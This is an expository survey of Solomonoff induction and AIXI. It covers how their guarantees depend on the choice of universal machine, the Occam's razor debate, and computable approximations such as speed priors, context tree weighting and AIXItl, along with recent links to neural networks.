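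This changes how the agents act. Suppose two copies of an agent play the prisoner's dilemma once. Each receives 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, it receives 1 and the other receives 0. An agent that expects its copy to make the same choice with probability 0.9 expects 0.54 from cooperating and 0.28 from defecting, so it cooperates. This is evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by the outcome the agent should expect given that it has taken that action. Causal decision theory recommends defecting, because the agent's choice doesn't affect the copy's, and defecting gives a higher reward whatever the copy does.

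*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* argues for the evidential answer because an agent inside the world should take such similarities into account. AIXI's Bayesian updating doesn't settle the dispute, since it treats actions as choices, not data. The paper proves that its agents approach a subjective equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is close to the best response given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are. The paper also describes a stricter equilibrium that uses the true similarities.

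## How much depends on the choice of universal machine

Each universal machine has its own version of K, of M and of AIXI. Switching machines changes complexities and error bounds by at most a constant, though the constant can be enormous. The change in AIXI's behaviour has no such bound, and a badly chosen machine can make the agent stick to almost any fixed policy. The choice also affects the claim that Solomonoff's prior justifies a preference for simple explanations.

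### What the invariance theorem bounds

By the invariance theorem, for any two suitable universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that the complexities K_U(x) and K_V(x) differ by at most c for every string x. The constant depends on U and V but not on x. If c is 1,000 bits, the two complexities of a billion-bit string differ by at most a millionth of a bit per symbol.

If we choose the string before the machine, there is no bound on how much the choice of machine can matter. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller takes an ordinary universal machine U and a string s of a million coin flips, which almost certainly has no short program on U. He then defines a machine V that prints s if the first bit of its input is 0 and runs U on the rest of the input if the first bit is 1. V is universal because it can run any program for U with a 1 added to the front. But K_V(s) is 1,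 and the probability that V prints s on random coin-flip input is above 1/2, compared with about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ for U.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the constant for this pair of machines is about a million. U can simulate V only with a program that contains s. As Sterkenburg points out, the difference between a given string's complexities on two machines can therefore be arbitrarily large. However, no machine can give many strings such short programs, because there are few short programs on any machine.

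### What 1,000 bits can change

Suppose the shortest program for the true source μ has 500 bits on U and 1,500 bits on V, while a rival hypothesis ν takes 1,000 bits on both. If we ignore the smaller constants, the earlier bounds give:

| | Machine U | Machine V |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum number of errors if μ is deterministic | 500 | 1,500 |
| Maximum expected number of forecasts wrong by 0.1 or more | about 17,300 | about 52,000 |
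| Prior odds of μ against ν | 2⁵⁰⁰ to 1 | 1 to 2⁵⁰⁰ |

Since 2⁵⁰⁰ is over 10¹⁵⁰, users of the two machines start out almost certain of opposite hypotheses. The amount of data needed to overcome a difference of 1,000 bits depends on how far apart the hypotheses' predictions are. A deterministic rule gains one bit per observation on the fair-coin hypothesis, so 1,000 observations are enough. If a coin shows 1 with probability 0.8, it takes about 3,600 tosses on average, and if the probability is 0.51, it takes about 3.5 million.

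V's extra log loss is at most 1,500 bits, which is negligible over a million symbols. But the bound guarantees nothing useful over the first 1,500 symbols, because a predictor that always assigns probability 1/2 also loses only 1,500 bits over them.

### Agreement in the limit

If the data come from a computable source μ, the forecasts of M converge to μ's with probability 1, whichever universal machine is used to define M. The forecasts from any two machines therefore converge to each other. But the time they take to become accurate depends on the machine, and even for the sequence 000…, no upper bound on that time holds for all universal machines.

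This can be shown with a machine W that depends on a chosen number m. If the input starts with fewer than m ones (possibly none) followed by a 0, W prints one 0 for each of those ones and then prints 1s forever. If the input starts with m ones, W runs U on the rest. Before any data, the input 0 has probability 1/2 and makes W print 1s from the start. If the first symbol is 0, only inputs that start with 1 remain, and half of their probability belongs to the input 10, which makes W print a 1 next. The same happens at every step until m zeros have appeared, so W's forecast slightly favours a 1 each time. With m = 1,000, W makes 1,000 errors in a row on a sequence of 0s. After that, its forecasts are identical to U's.

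W is universal. Its errors stay within the halving bound because its shortest program for 000… has more than 1,000 bits. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) makes the same point about the bound, that there is no guarantee of fewer than m errors on a sequence whose shortest program is longer than m bits.

The disagreement can last forever on sequences without a computable source. Sterkenburg proved that for any two of Solomonoff's predictors, there are sequences on which their forecasts do not converge to each other. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, adds that only someone who uses the uncomputable predictor itself can appeal to convergence, since computable approximations don't converge on every computable source.

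### The search for a natural machine

V and W look contrived, and a criterion that excludes them would help. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, Hutter listed identifying "natural" machines among the open problems and ranked it the hardest. One proposal is to accept a machine only if it and some reference machine can simulate each other with short programs. This excludes V, but someone still has to choose the reference machine.

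Müller tried to avoid choosing a machine, reasoning that unnatural machines are hard to simulate. V can simulate U after reading a single 1, while U needs about a million particular bits to simulate V. A random walk between the two could move from V to U with probability 1/2 and from U to V with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. In the long run, it would spend only about 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁹⁹⁹ of its time at V. If a walk over all universal machines also settled into fixed long-run shares of time, each machine's share would be a natural weight for it. Averaging the machines' probabilities with these weights would give a universal prior that depends on no particular machine.

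In Müller's walk, a machine reads a random bit and thereby turns into another machine, the one that treats the rest of the input in the same way. The walk avoids bits that lead to machines that aren't universal. Müller proved that it has no long-run distribution, using an endless chain of universal machines M₁, M₂, M₃, …. Machine Mᵢ reads i bits. If they are all 0, it turns into an ordinary universal machine, and otherwise it turns into Mᵢ₊₁. The probability of leaving the chain is 1/2 at the first machine, 1/4 at the second and 1/8 at the third, so the probability of never leaving it is

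1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × … ≈ 0.289.

The walk can reach M₁ from any universal machine and then move along the chain forever without returning. The long-run fraction of time it spends at any given machine is therefore 0.

Some smaller sets of machines do have a long-run distribution. In one of Müller's examples, every machine in the set resets to a fixed universal machine whenever a particular word appears in the input. But the distribution depends on the word and the fixed machine. More generally, if we take any set that works and rename the outputs of all its machines by the same computable rule, such as swapping 0s and 1s, the new set works equally well, and the walk gives no reason to prefer either set.

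Müller expects every other attempt to fail for the same reason. For example, a physicist describing the state of a gas as a string can write the particles' positions before or after their velocities, and nothing in mathematics makes either format the right one. Hutter also lists a similar puzzle from philosophy about emeralds. "All emeralds are green" seems simpler than "all emeralds found until 2020 are green and all later ones are blue". But in a language with the word "grue" for "green until 2020 and blue afterwards", the second hypothesis becomes "all emeralds are grue", and the first one needs a date.

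Müller's argument does not rule out choosing a machine on non-mathematical grounds, such as how physical computers work. Sterkenburg objects that an argument for one machine looks very much like an argument for a particular inductive bias, which the theory was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Priors that lock in a policy

Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI depends substantially on the choice of universal machine. Their constructions use the fact that a universal mixture remains universal when mixed with any other lower semicomputable environment, however large that environment's share is. In 2009 Hutter had still expected AIXI to be essentially independent of the machine, although he noted that nobody had proved it.

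Take any computable policy π, such as "always do nothing", and a small number ε. The construction has three steps.

1. Let ξ be an ordinary universal mixture. Define an environment ν that produces percepts with the same probabilities as ξ as long as the agent acts as π would. After the first deviation, ν gives a reward of 0 forever.
2. Form a new universal mixture ξ′ = ½ν + ½εξ. The total weight is below 1, and after rescaling, ν has a share of 1/(1 + ε) and ξ a share of ε/(1 + ε).
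3. While the agent follows π, both parts give the same probability to everything it sees, so these shares never change.

Following π is worth as much under ξ′ as under ξ, because ν and ξ are the same as long as the agent follows π. Deviating is worth nothing in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so its value under ξ′ is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. AIXI with this prior therefore follows π as long as it expects more than ε from doing so. For example, if π is to do nothing and ε = 0.01, an agent that expects a value of 0.02 from π keeps doing nothing, because it expects less than 0.01 from any other action. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior.

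As in the example of the safe and the risky action, the dogmatic agent never gets data that test the belief controlling its behaviour. It would have to disobey to learn that nothing terrible happens when it does. A predictor with a bad prior does discover its mistakes, because it observes the next bit whatever it forecast.

A bad prior can make AIXI do poorly even on tasks that Solomonoff's predictor handles well. Suppose the agent earns 1 for each correctly predicted bit and 0 for each wrong one, and let π be a policy that gets only every third bit right. Its average reward of 1/3 is well above ε, so AIXI with the matching prior also predicts only a third of the bits correctly, which is worse than guessing at random. The problem disappears if the agent cares only about the next reward. When π is about to choose the wrong bit, such an agent eventually expects almost no reward from following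 π, so it has little to lose by trying the other bit.

A different construction makes AIXI indifferent between all actions. Suppose the agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and only its first m rewards count. The new machine first reads m random bits. At step t, it flips the agent's action if the tth bit is 1, then passes the action to an ordinary environment program. Whatever the agent does, the program receives a random sequence of actions, so all policies have the same value. AIXI's behaviour then depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

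The lengths of the simulation programs show how unnatural these machines are. The constants c in the table depend on U and on the construction.

| Machine | Extra bits to run U on it | Extra bits to run it on U | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Müller's V | 1 | about 1,000,000 | one random string has probability above 1/2 |
| Indifference prior | m | at most K(m) + c | all policies are equally good for m steps |
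| Dogmatic prior | at most −log ε, rounded up | at most K(π) + K(ε) + c | AIXI follows π while it expects more than ε |

For ε = 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only 7 extra bits to run U. For prediction, 7 bits would mean at most about 7 more errors, but here they can make the agent lose nearly all the reward it could have had. If π is simple, U also needs only a short program to simulate the dogmatic machine. Requiring short programs in both directions would therefore rule out V and an indifference prior with a large m, but not a machine that makes AIXI do nothing.

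These results show that universality alone cannot guarantee good behaviour, though they don't show that AIXI would behave badly on a machine people would actually choose. Adding exploration, as BayesExp does, removes the dependence on the choice of machine in the long run, but the agent then has to explore the traps too.

### Every policy is Pareto optimal

Hutter's original guarantee, that AIXI is Pareto optimal, holds for every universal prior, including the dogmatic ones. But it doesn't protect against a dogmatic prior, because every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. For any policy and any rival that acts differently, some environment gives the policy more reward than the rival. That environment only has to encode one finite history and one action, so it is computable even if the policy isn't. It also has finitely many states, so the result holds for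 much smaller classes as well.

The Legg-Hutter measure does rank policies, but the ranking depends on the prior. Leike and Hutter prove this in several ways:

- If we keep the measure fixed and give AIXI a dogmatic prior for a very bad policy, its score can be as close as we like to the lowest possible.
- If we keep AIXI fixed, we can change the measure. Put 99.9 per cent of the weight on an environment that gives a reward of 0 forever if the agent's first action is the one AIXI takes, and a reward of 1 forever otherwise. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, and any policy with a different first action scores at least 0.999.
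- For any computable policy, including "do nothing", some universal prior puts its score within ε of the maximum.

Hutter also proved that AIXI is "balanced Pareto optimal". Leike shows that this is equivalent to having the highest Legg-Hutter score, so balanced Pareto optimality depends on the machine in the same way. Shane Legg and Joel Veness suggested choosing a symmetric prior, under which a policy of random actions scores exactly 1/2. This fixes a reference point on the scale, but many priors are symmetric, so symmetry alone doesn't determine which one to use.

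Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. An agent can be optimal by the standard of one universal machine and close to the worst by the standard of another.

### Does the universal prior justify Occam's razor?

Solomonoff's prior gives simple hypotheses more weight, and its predictions provably converge to the truth. Several authors connect these two facts. Hutter writes that the best predictions can be shown to be those based on the shortest description of the data. In *Algorithmic Randomness as Foundation of Inductive Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2011) describes science as the application of Ockham's razor, because simple explanations are more likely to predict correctly. Rathmanner and Hutter claim that the universal prior can provide a foundation for Ockham's razor. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) review this debate in *Deep neural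 networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* and consider it unresolved.

Sterkenburg found the argument implied in many places and set it out in steps. With its assumptions made explicit, it runs as follows:

1. A string is simple if it has a short program on a universal machine. This measure is objective, because universal machines agree up to a constant.
2. M gives more probability to strings with shorter programs, so its forecasts favour whichever next bit keeps the whole sequence simpler.
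3. M's forecasts converge to the truth whenever the source is computable.
4. Essentially every source that we could meet is computable.
5. Therefore a preference for simplicity leads to the truth in essentially every case, whether or not the world is simple.

Machine dependence weakens the first premise, and the fourth is an assumption about nature. Sterkenburg's main objection, that "We got out what we put in, after all," would stand even if both were true. By the representation theorem, the predictors based on universal machines are exactly the Bayesian mixtures of all lower semicomputable semimeasures with computable weights. The second premise then says that using M means assuming the data come from one of these semimeasures, and the third says that M succeeds if they do. The third premise is therefore an instance of the ordinary consistency of Bayesian mixtures, which holds for any countable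 list of hypotheses.

The convergence proof uses only dominance, which requires every hypothesis to have some positive weight but doesn't require simpler hypotheses to have more. If we reversed the order of the weights on the thousand simplest hypotheses, the mixture's forecasts would still converge for every computable source. There are also universal semimeasures that no universal machine produces from coin flips, and their forecasts converge too.

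Even the link between short programs and high probability depends on how we describe the prior. Suppose we choose each bit of a program by flipping a coin that shows 1 with probability 0.7. A program of a hundred 1s then has probability 0.7¹⁰⁰, or about 2⁻⁵¹, while a program of sixty 0s has probability 0.3⁶⁰, or about 2⁻¹⁰⁴, so the longer program is far more probable. Yet the representation theorem also shows that the universal machines, taken together, produce exactly the same set of priors from this coin as from a fair one.

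Sterkenburg considers the reply that the conclusion of every mathematical proof is already contained in its assumptions, yet it can still be valuable to learn that two very different-looking properties coincide. This reply works only if short programs capture a natural notion of simplicity. One argument that they do starts from the fact that a description is useless without a method for decoding it. By the Church-Turing thesis, a Turing machine can carry out any such method, so a universal machine can use every regularity that any method of description can. Against this, Sterkenburg notes that every predictor favours what is simple in its own code, and calling one code the measure of simplicity brings back the problem of choosing a machine.

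A stronger reply is that dominance guarantees convergence but says nothing about its speed, which depends on the weights. Let w be any computable way of assigning weights to the hypotheses on the list. By the same reasoning as in the coding theorem,

2^(−K(i)) ≥ 2^(−K(w) − c) w(i) for every i.

A mixture with simplicity weights therefore loses at most K(w) + c bits more than a mixture that uses w. The reverse is false for every computable w. Some hypotheses far down the list, such as number 2¹⁰⁰⁰, have very short descriptions, and w gives some of these far too little weight. On those hypotheses, the loss bound for the mixture with w can exceed the bound for the simplicity mixture by any number of bits.

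Simplicity matters in this comparison, but less than the original argument requires. Suppose w puts half its weight on a single hypothesis that takes 10,000 bits to describe. If that hypothesis is true, the mixture with w loses at most 1 bit more than the true source, while the bound for simplicity weights is about 10,000 bits. This is consistent with the inequality because a program for w has to contain the hypothesis, so K(w) is also about 10,000 bits. Someone with good reason to expect a complicated source would do better with w, and the theorem doesn't show that they should expect a simple one.

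## What computable approximations keep and lose

Running universal prediction on a real computer requires replacing M with a computable approximation. One method penalizes programs for their running time, and another computes an exact mixture over a much smaller set of hypotheses. Neither can learn every computable pattern, but both keep guarantees for narrower classes of sources. Researchers disagree about whether M is still useful as the standard that such methods approach.

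### Time limits and Levin's Kt

The simplest computable version of Kolmogorov complexity adds a time limit. The time-bounded complexity of x is the length of the shortest program that prints x and halts within t steps. A program can compute it by trying every candidate of up to t bits, since a machine can read no more than that in t steps. As t grows, the value falls to K(x), but no computable function of x gives a t large enough to reach it.

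A fixed limit treats a program that misses it by one step like a program that never halts. Leonid Levin proposed a gradual penalty:

Kt(x) = the minimum of ℓ(p) + log t(p, x) over all programs p that print x,

where t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes. Doubling the running time costs as much as adding one bit. If a 100-bit program prints x in 2⁴⁰ steps and a 120-bit program does so in 2¹⁰ steps, their costs are 140 and 130, so Kt favours the longer program. Kt is computable. A program that simply contains x gives an upper bound b on the cost, and no program longer than b bits or slower than 2ᵇ steps can improve on it.

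### Levin search

Levin search tries programs in order of this cost. In phase i, it runs every program p of at most i bits for 2^(i − ℓ(p)) steps. In phase 10, for example, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps and a 10-bit program gets one. The next phase restarts these programs with twice as many steps each.

A program of length ℓ that needs t steps finishes in the first phase i with i ≥ ℓ + log t. If the programs are prefix-free, phase i takes at most 2ⁱ steps in total by the Kraft inequality, so the search finishes running this program in fewer than 4 · 2^ℓ · t steps. For a 10-bit program that needs 1,024 steps, this bound is about four million steps.

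Levin search suits problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a large number. If some program of length ℓ finds the factors in t steps, Levin search finds them within 4 · 2^ℓ · t steps, plus the time for checking. The factor 4 · 2^ℓ doesn't depend on the number to be factored, so apart from checking, the search time grows no faster than the running time of the best program. But for a 100-bit program, this factor is about 5 × 10³⁰.

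### The speed prior

A speed prior applies the same penalty to probabilities. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the first one in 2002, and Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, introduced a variant with a simpler formula:

S(x) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p))/t(p, x) over all minimal programs p for x.

The formula for S is the formula for M with each program's contribution divided by its running time. Under S, outputs that take more than a million steps to compute have a total probability of at most one in a million, while M has no such limit.

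S predicts well if the source μ is estimable in polynomial time. This means that some program computes μ(x) to within a constant factor, and the number of steps it takes grows no faster than a power of the length of x. The proof adapts the argument for M's dominance.

1. For a string x of n bits, the sampling routine from that argument has an input of at most −log μ(x) bits plus a constant.
2. With this input, the routine prints x in at most g(n) steps, where g is a polynomial. So S(x) is at least a constant times μ(x)/g(n).
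3. The extra log loss of S is therefore at most log g(n) plus a constant, and the logarithm of a polynomial grows only like log n.

Suppose that μ has a 100-bit program and that g(n) is n³. Over the first million symbols, the time penalty adds at most about 60 bits to S's loss. Ignoring constants, the bound on the expected number of forecasts that are wrong by 0.1 or more is about 3,470 for M and 5,540 for S. The bound for M stays fixed however long the sequence gets, while the bound for S keeps rising slowly.

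Hutter's bound on decisions, 2D + 2√(LD), also holds, but D now grows like log n. On a deterministic sequence computable in polynomial time, S makes at most a constant times log n errors.

The ratio S(x)/μ(x) may fall to 0, but no faster than 1/g(n) up to a constant. S therefore weakly dominates μ and merges with it almost weakly, so bad forecasts become rare but may never stop. Strong merging fails, at least if we don't rescale the forecasts. Printing n bits takes at least n steps, so S gives all strings of length n a total probability of at most 1/n. In the limit, S gives probability 0 to the sequence going on forever.

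Schmidhuber's prior penalizes length twice, because a program p has weight roughly 2^(−2ℓ(p))/t(p, x). The shortest program for a string of n fair coin tosses usually has about n bits, so the same proof allows an extra loss of n bits, which is no better than the bound for a predictor that learns nothing. Filan and colleagues prove a guarantee for his prior only on deterministic sequences, and suspect that it doesn't extend to random ones.

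| | Schmidhuber's prior | S |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors on deterministic polynomial-time sequences | order log n | order log n |
| Random sources estimable in polynomial time | no known guarantee | D of order log n |
| Known computing time for any string | exponential | doubly exponential |
| Known computing time along a polynomial-time sequence | polynomial | exponential |

The known algorithm for both priors runs the phases of Levin search and adds up the contributions it finds. After k phases, the missing contributions to Schmidhuber's prior total at most 2⁻ᵏ, so a number of phases proportional to n is enough. The missing contributions to S can total as much as about 2/k. A 20-bit string can have a probability of around one in a million, so the algorithm may need millions of phases for S, and phase k alone takes over 2ᵏ steps.

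No polynomial-time algorithm exists for either prior. If one did, we could use Putnam's construction to compute an adversarial sequence in polynomial time. S would have to make few errors on this sequence, yet it would get every bit wrong.

Fixing the limits in advance avoids this conflict. In 1989 Vladimir Vovk constructed a polynomial-time predictor for sources whose probabilities a program can calculate within a chosen time, such as n³ steps, while reading a limited number of bits. The predictor's own adversarial sequence takes longer than the chosen time to compute, so it isn't one of these sources. S needs no such limit but takes far longer to compute.

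### Context tree weighting

Some mixtures can be calculated exactly with little computation. Frans Willems, Yuri Shtarkov and Tjalling Tjalkens published one of the best known, context tree weighting, in 1995. Its hypotheses are sources in which the probability of the next bit depends on at most the last d bits, called the context. A tree specifies which contexts matter, and each leaf has its own unknown probability that the next bit is 1.

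With d = 1 there are two trees. One ignores the past and uses a single coin. The other has one coin for bits that follow a 0 and another for bits that follow a 1. Suppose the agent has just seen a 0 and then observes 10101010. Laplace's formula, s! f!/(n + 1)!, gives the probability of the bits that belong to each coin (the standard method uses a slightly different formula):

| Coin | Bits it has to explain | Probability |
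| --- | --- | --- |
| any context | 10101010 | 4! 4!/9! = 0.0016 |
| after a 0 | 1111 | 4!/5! = 0.2 |
| after a 1 | 0000 | 4!/5! = 0.2 |

With equal prior weights, the mixture's probability for the data is

½ × 0.0016 + ½ × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0208.

The tree with two coins now has about 96 per cent of the posterior weight. It forecasts a 1 with probability 5/6, compared with 1/2 for the single coin, so the mixture's forecast is 0.82.

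For greater depths, the method applies the same formula at every context s:

W(s) = ½L(s) + ½W(0s)W(1s),

where L(s) is Laplace's probability for the bits that followed s, and 0s and 1s are the contexts that go back one bit further. At the maximum depth, W(s) is just L(s). Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for every possible tree, so W(ε) is the exact Bayesian mixture. With d = 2 there are five trees. The single coin has prior weight 1/2 and each of the other four has 1/8.

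The number of trees grows from 26 for d = 3 to about 2 × 10¹¹ for d = 6. But a new bit changes W only at the contexts that end the current record, and there are seven of these for d = 6. Seven small calculations per bit therefore give the same result as averaging over all 200 billion trees, each with every possible combination of biases.

The regret bound still holds. Relative to the best choice of two coins, the d = 1 mixture loses at most 1 bit for the prior weight, plus log(k + 1) bits for each coin, where k is the number of symbols that coin is used to predict. Over a million symbols, the total loss is at most 39 bits.

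The method can't capture any pattern that doesn't fit a tree. Suppose each bit repeats the one 100 places earlier with probability 0.9, and the first 100 bits are random. The last ten bits then contain no information about the next one, so the average loss of a mixture with d = 10 stays at about 1 bit per symbol. M's average loss would approach 0.47 bits per symbol, the lowest possible.

### Two ways to approximate AIXI

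Joel Veness and colleagues extended context tree weighting to predict percepts from actions and in 2011 combined it with a randomized search over future actions. The resulting agent learned to play small games, including a simplified version of Pac-Man. Other approximations to AIXI keep a much larger class of environments but are too slow to run.

Hutter proposed the best known of them, AIXItl, in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*. It considers every policy with a program of at most l bits that takes at most t steps for each action. Besides an action, each policy outputs an estimate of its own future reward. The agent can't check such an estimate by calculating the true value, because that value depends on the uncomputable mixture ξ. It could not simply trust the estimates either, since a policy that always reported the maximum would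 win. AIXItl therefore relies on proofs:

1. Before it starts, the agent goes through all strings up to a chosen length and checks which of them are valid proofs that some policy never overestimates its own value.
2. At every step, it runs each policy that has such a proof for t steps.
3. It takes the action of the policy with the highest estimate. A policy that doesn't finish in time gets an estimate of 0.

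At each step, AIXItl takes the action of the policy with the highest estimate among those that are within the limits and whose estimates have a short enough proof. Hutter gives the time per step as about t · 2ˡ. With l = 100, this means running around 10³⁰ policies, and the search for proofs also takes exponential time. AIXItl ignores any policy whose estimates have no short proof, however well that policy performs.

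Leike and Hutter's limit-computable agent, whose policy is within ε of optimal, can be approximated without using proofs. The program that estimates the value of each action runs for a fixed time, and the agent then takes the action with the highest estimate. A long enough run gives a nearly optimal action, but as with other approximations in the limit, there is no error bound. AIXItl has a guarantee for every choice of its time and length limits, but only in comparison with policies that meet those limits.

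Both agents are computable, so for each there is a computable environment that punishes every action it takes, like the one in the proof that AIXI is uncomputable. More computing time changes which environment this is but can't remove the problem.

### The case for a gold standard

Solomonoff wrote in 1997 that algorithmic probability could serve as "a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems". Sterkenburg compares this to work in epistemology on norms of rationality that people can approach but not satisfy. Similarly, if one puts a time limit on the programs in the definition of M, the result approaches M as the limit grows.

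Recent work on neural networks has given the idea new support. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Jordi Grau-Moya, Hutter and colleagues trained networks to predict the output of random programs on a universal machine. Average log loss is lowest when a predictor's forecasts equal the true conditional probabilities, so a network that learned perfectly from time-limited random programs would make the same forecasts as a time-limited version of M.

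According to *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, transformers, the kind of network behind today's large language models, did better on this task than the other networks. They did worse on sequences of unfamiliar length, which the paper attributes to how they encode the positions of symbols. The test data came from the same kind of source as the training data, so the experiment is evidence that a network can learn such a prior, but it doesn't test whether this prior suits text or images.

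Mingard and colleagues looked for a bias toward simple functions in untrained neural networks. They gave a network random parameters, recorded which Boolean function it computed, and repeated this many times. A Boolean function takes bits as input and outputs a single bit. Each function f appeared with a frequency of roughly 2^(−C(f)), where C(f) is a complexity estimate based on Lempel-Ziv compression. A function with an estimate 20 bits lower would appear about a million times as often. The result hardly depended on how they drew the parameters. They suggest that this bias helps explain why networks generalize well when real data are also simple, and they note a qualitative similarity to Solomonoff's prior.

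The similarity depends on how well Lempel-Ziv complexity approximates Kolmogorov complexity. Both are low for repetitive outputs, but they differ widely for outputs like the digits of π.

### Neth's dilemma

The two best-known problems with Solomonoff's prior are that it is uncomputable and that it depends on an arbitrary choice of machine. Defenders reply to the first that one can use a computable approximation, and to the second that the forecasts of all versions of the prior converge in the limit. Neth argues that these replies are incompatible, because the convergence theorem applies only to the uncomputable predictors.

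Putnam's construction shows that two computable approximations can disagree forever, even on data from a computable source. For any computable approximation A, it produces an adversarial sequence on which A never gives the correct bit a probability above 2/3. The sequence is computable, so another universal machine can have a very short program for it. An approximation B based on that machine can learn the sequence and predict it with growing confidence.

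A program can compute the speed prior, S, to any chosen accuracy. The results about S hold for every universal machine that simulates others with at most a polynomial slowdown. So on sources that can be estimated in polynomial time, two versions of S built on different machines of this kind give predictions that grow closer on average. This is a narrower claim than universal convergence, and it depends on nature's probabilities being easy to calculate.

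### Does every predictor approximate some universal prior?

Sterkenburg raises a more basic problem, which is that every computable predictor approximates some universal prior. For example, given a fixed time limit, we can design a universal machine that produces sequences according to Laplace's rule if its input starts with 0. If the input starts with 1, the machine waits until the time limit has passed and then behaves like an ordinary universal machine. Within the limit, the machine's prior gives the same forecasts as Laplace's rule. The claim that machine learning is approaching Solomonoff's ideal is therefore uninformative, because it is true whatever methods researchers develop.

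One possible requirement is to fix the machine before looking at the predictor. Grau-Moya and colleagues did this, and their networks could have failed to learn the chosen distribution. This still leaves open which machine to choose, and universal reliability can't settle that because every universal prior has it.

Sterkenburg finds the ideal equally weak as practical advice. Researchers can't use it to tell which of two approximations will work better in the near future, and every approximation loses the guarantee that made M attractive. The only advice left is to include as many hypotheses as possible, and he asks, "did we need all this math for that?" Advocates would add a preference for simpler hypotheses, but he thinks every predictor already has such a preference, relative to its own code. In his view, researchers would do better to ask which assumptions their methods rely on and which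 data those assumptions suit. He regards Mingard and colleagues' result as a useful start on that question, but doubts that Solomonoff's theory can complete the explanation.

This criticism doesn't affect the theorems about M. It also doesn't apply to methods like context tree weighting, whose guarantees hold for a stated class of sources and don't depend on how closely the method resembles M.

### Two results from 2026

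M predicts a single sequence, whereas a language model learns from a large collection of documents whose order should not matter. To handle such a collection, *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* puts prior weights on universal machines and treats each document as a separate output of the same unknown machine. The regret bound then applies to the whole collection, so if the true source has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the extra loss over a million documents averages at most 0.001 bits per document.

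The paper also proves that mixing universal priors in this way produces exactly the same class of priors for single sequences as Solomonoff's original definition. Updating on a collection of documents then amounts to replacing one universal machine with another that suits the data better. The choice of machine can therefore be interpreted as the product of training, but the result still depends on the initial weights over machines. The proposed ideal is also as uncomputable as M. The paper conjectures, but does not prove, that language models will resemble this ideal more closely as they improve.

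In *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, Troiani and Murfet (2026) connect M to models with continuous parameters, such as neural networks. Let Z be the probability a model gives to n observations after averaging over all its parameter settings, as Laplace did for the bias of a coin. Under some conditions on the model, they construct a single machine that gives any data a probability within a factor of about 5.2 of Z.

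The machine draws the parameters from the prior a few digits at a time. Before observation t, it draws enough digits to compute the natural logarithm of that observation's probability to within 1/t². These errors add up to at most π²/6, or about 1.64, however many observations there are, so they change the probability of the whole sequence by a factor of at most about 5.2. Since M dominates the machine's output distribution, M's log loss is at most −log Z plus a constant.

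For independent observations, and under further conditions, −log Z exceeds the loss of the best parameter setting by about λ log n, where λ is the model's learning coefficient. In ordinary statistical models, λ is half the number of parameters, but it can be much smaller in networks, where many settings give the same probabilities. With a million observations, the excess is about ten million bits if λ is 500,000 and about 20,000 bits if λ is 1,000. This measure of simplicity doesn't depend on the universal machine, because changing the machine changes only the constant in the bound.

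Defenders of the gold standard can use the theorem to link M precisely to a kind of simplicity that researchers measure in real networks. But the theorem gives only an upper bound on M's loss, and M could predict far better if the data has a shorter description that the model doesn't contain. The theorem shows that M predicts nearly as well as a full Bayesian average over a network's parameters, but it doesn't limit how much worse than M a trained network might predict. Ordinary training also selects one setting of the parameters instead of averaging over all of them.
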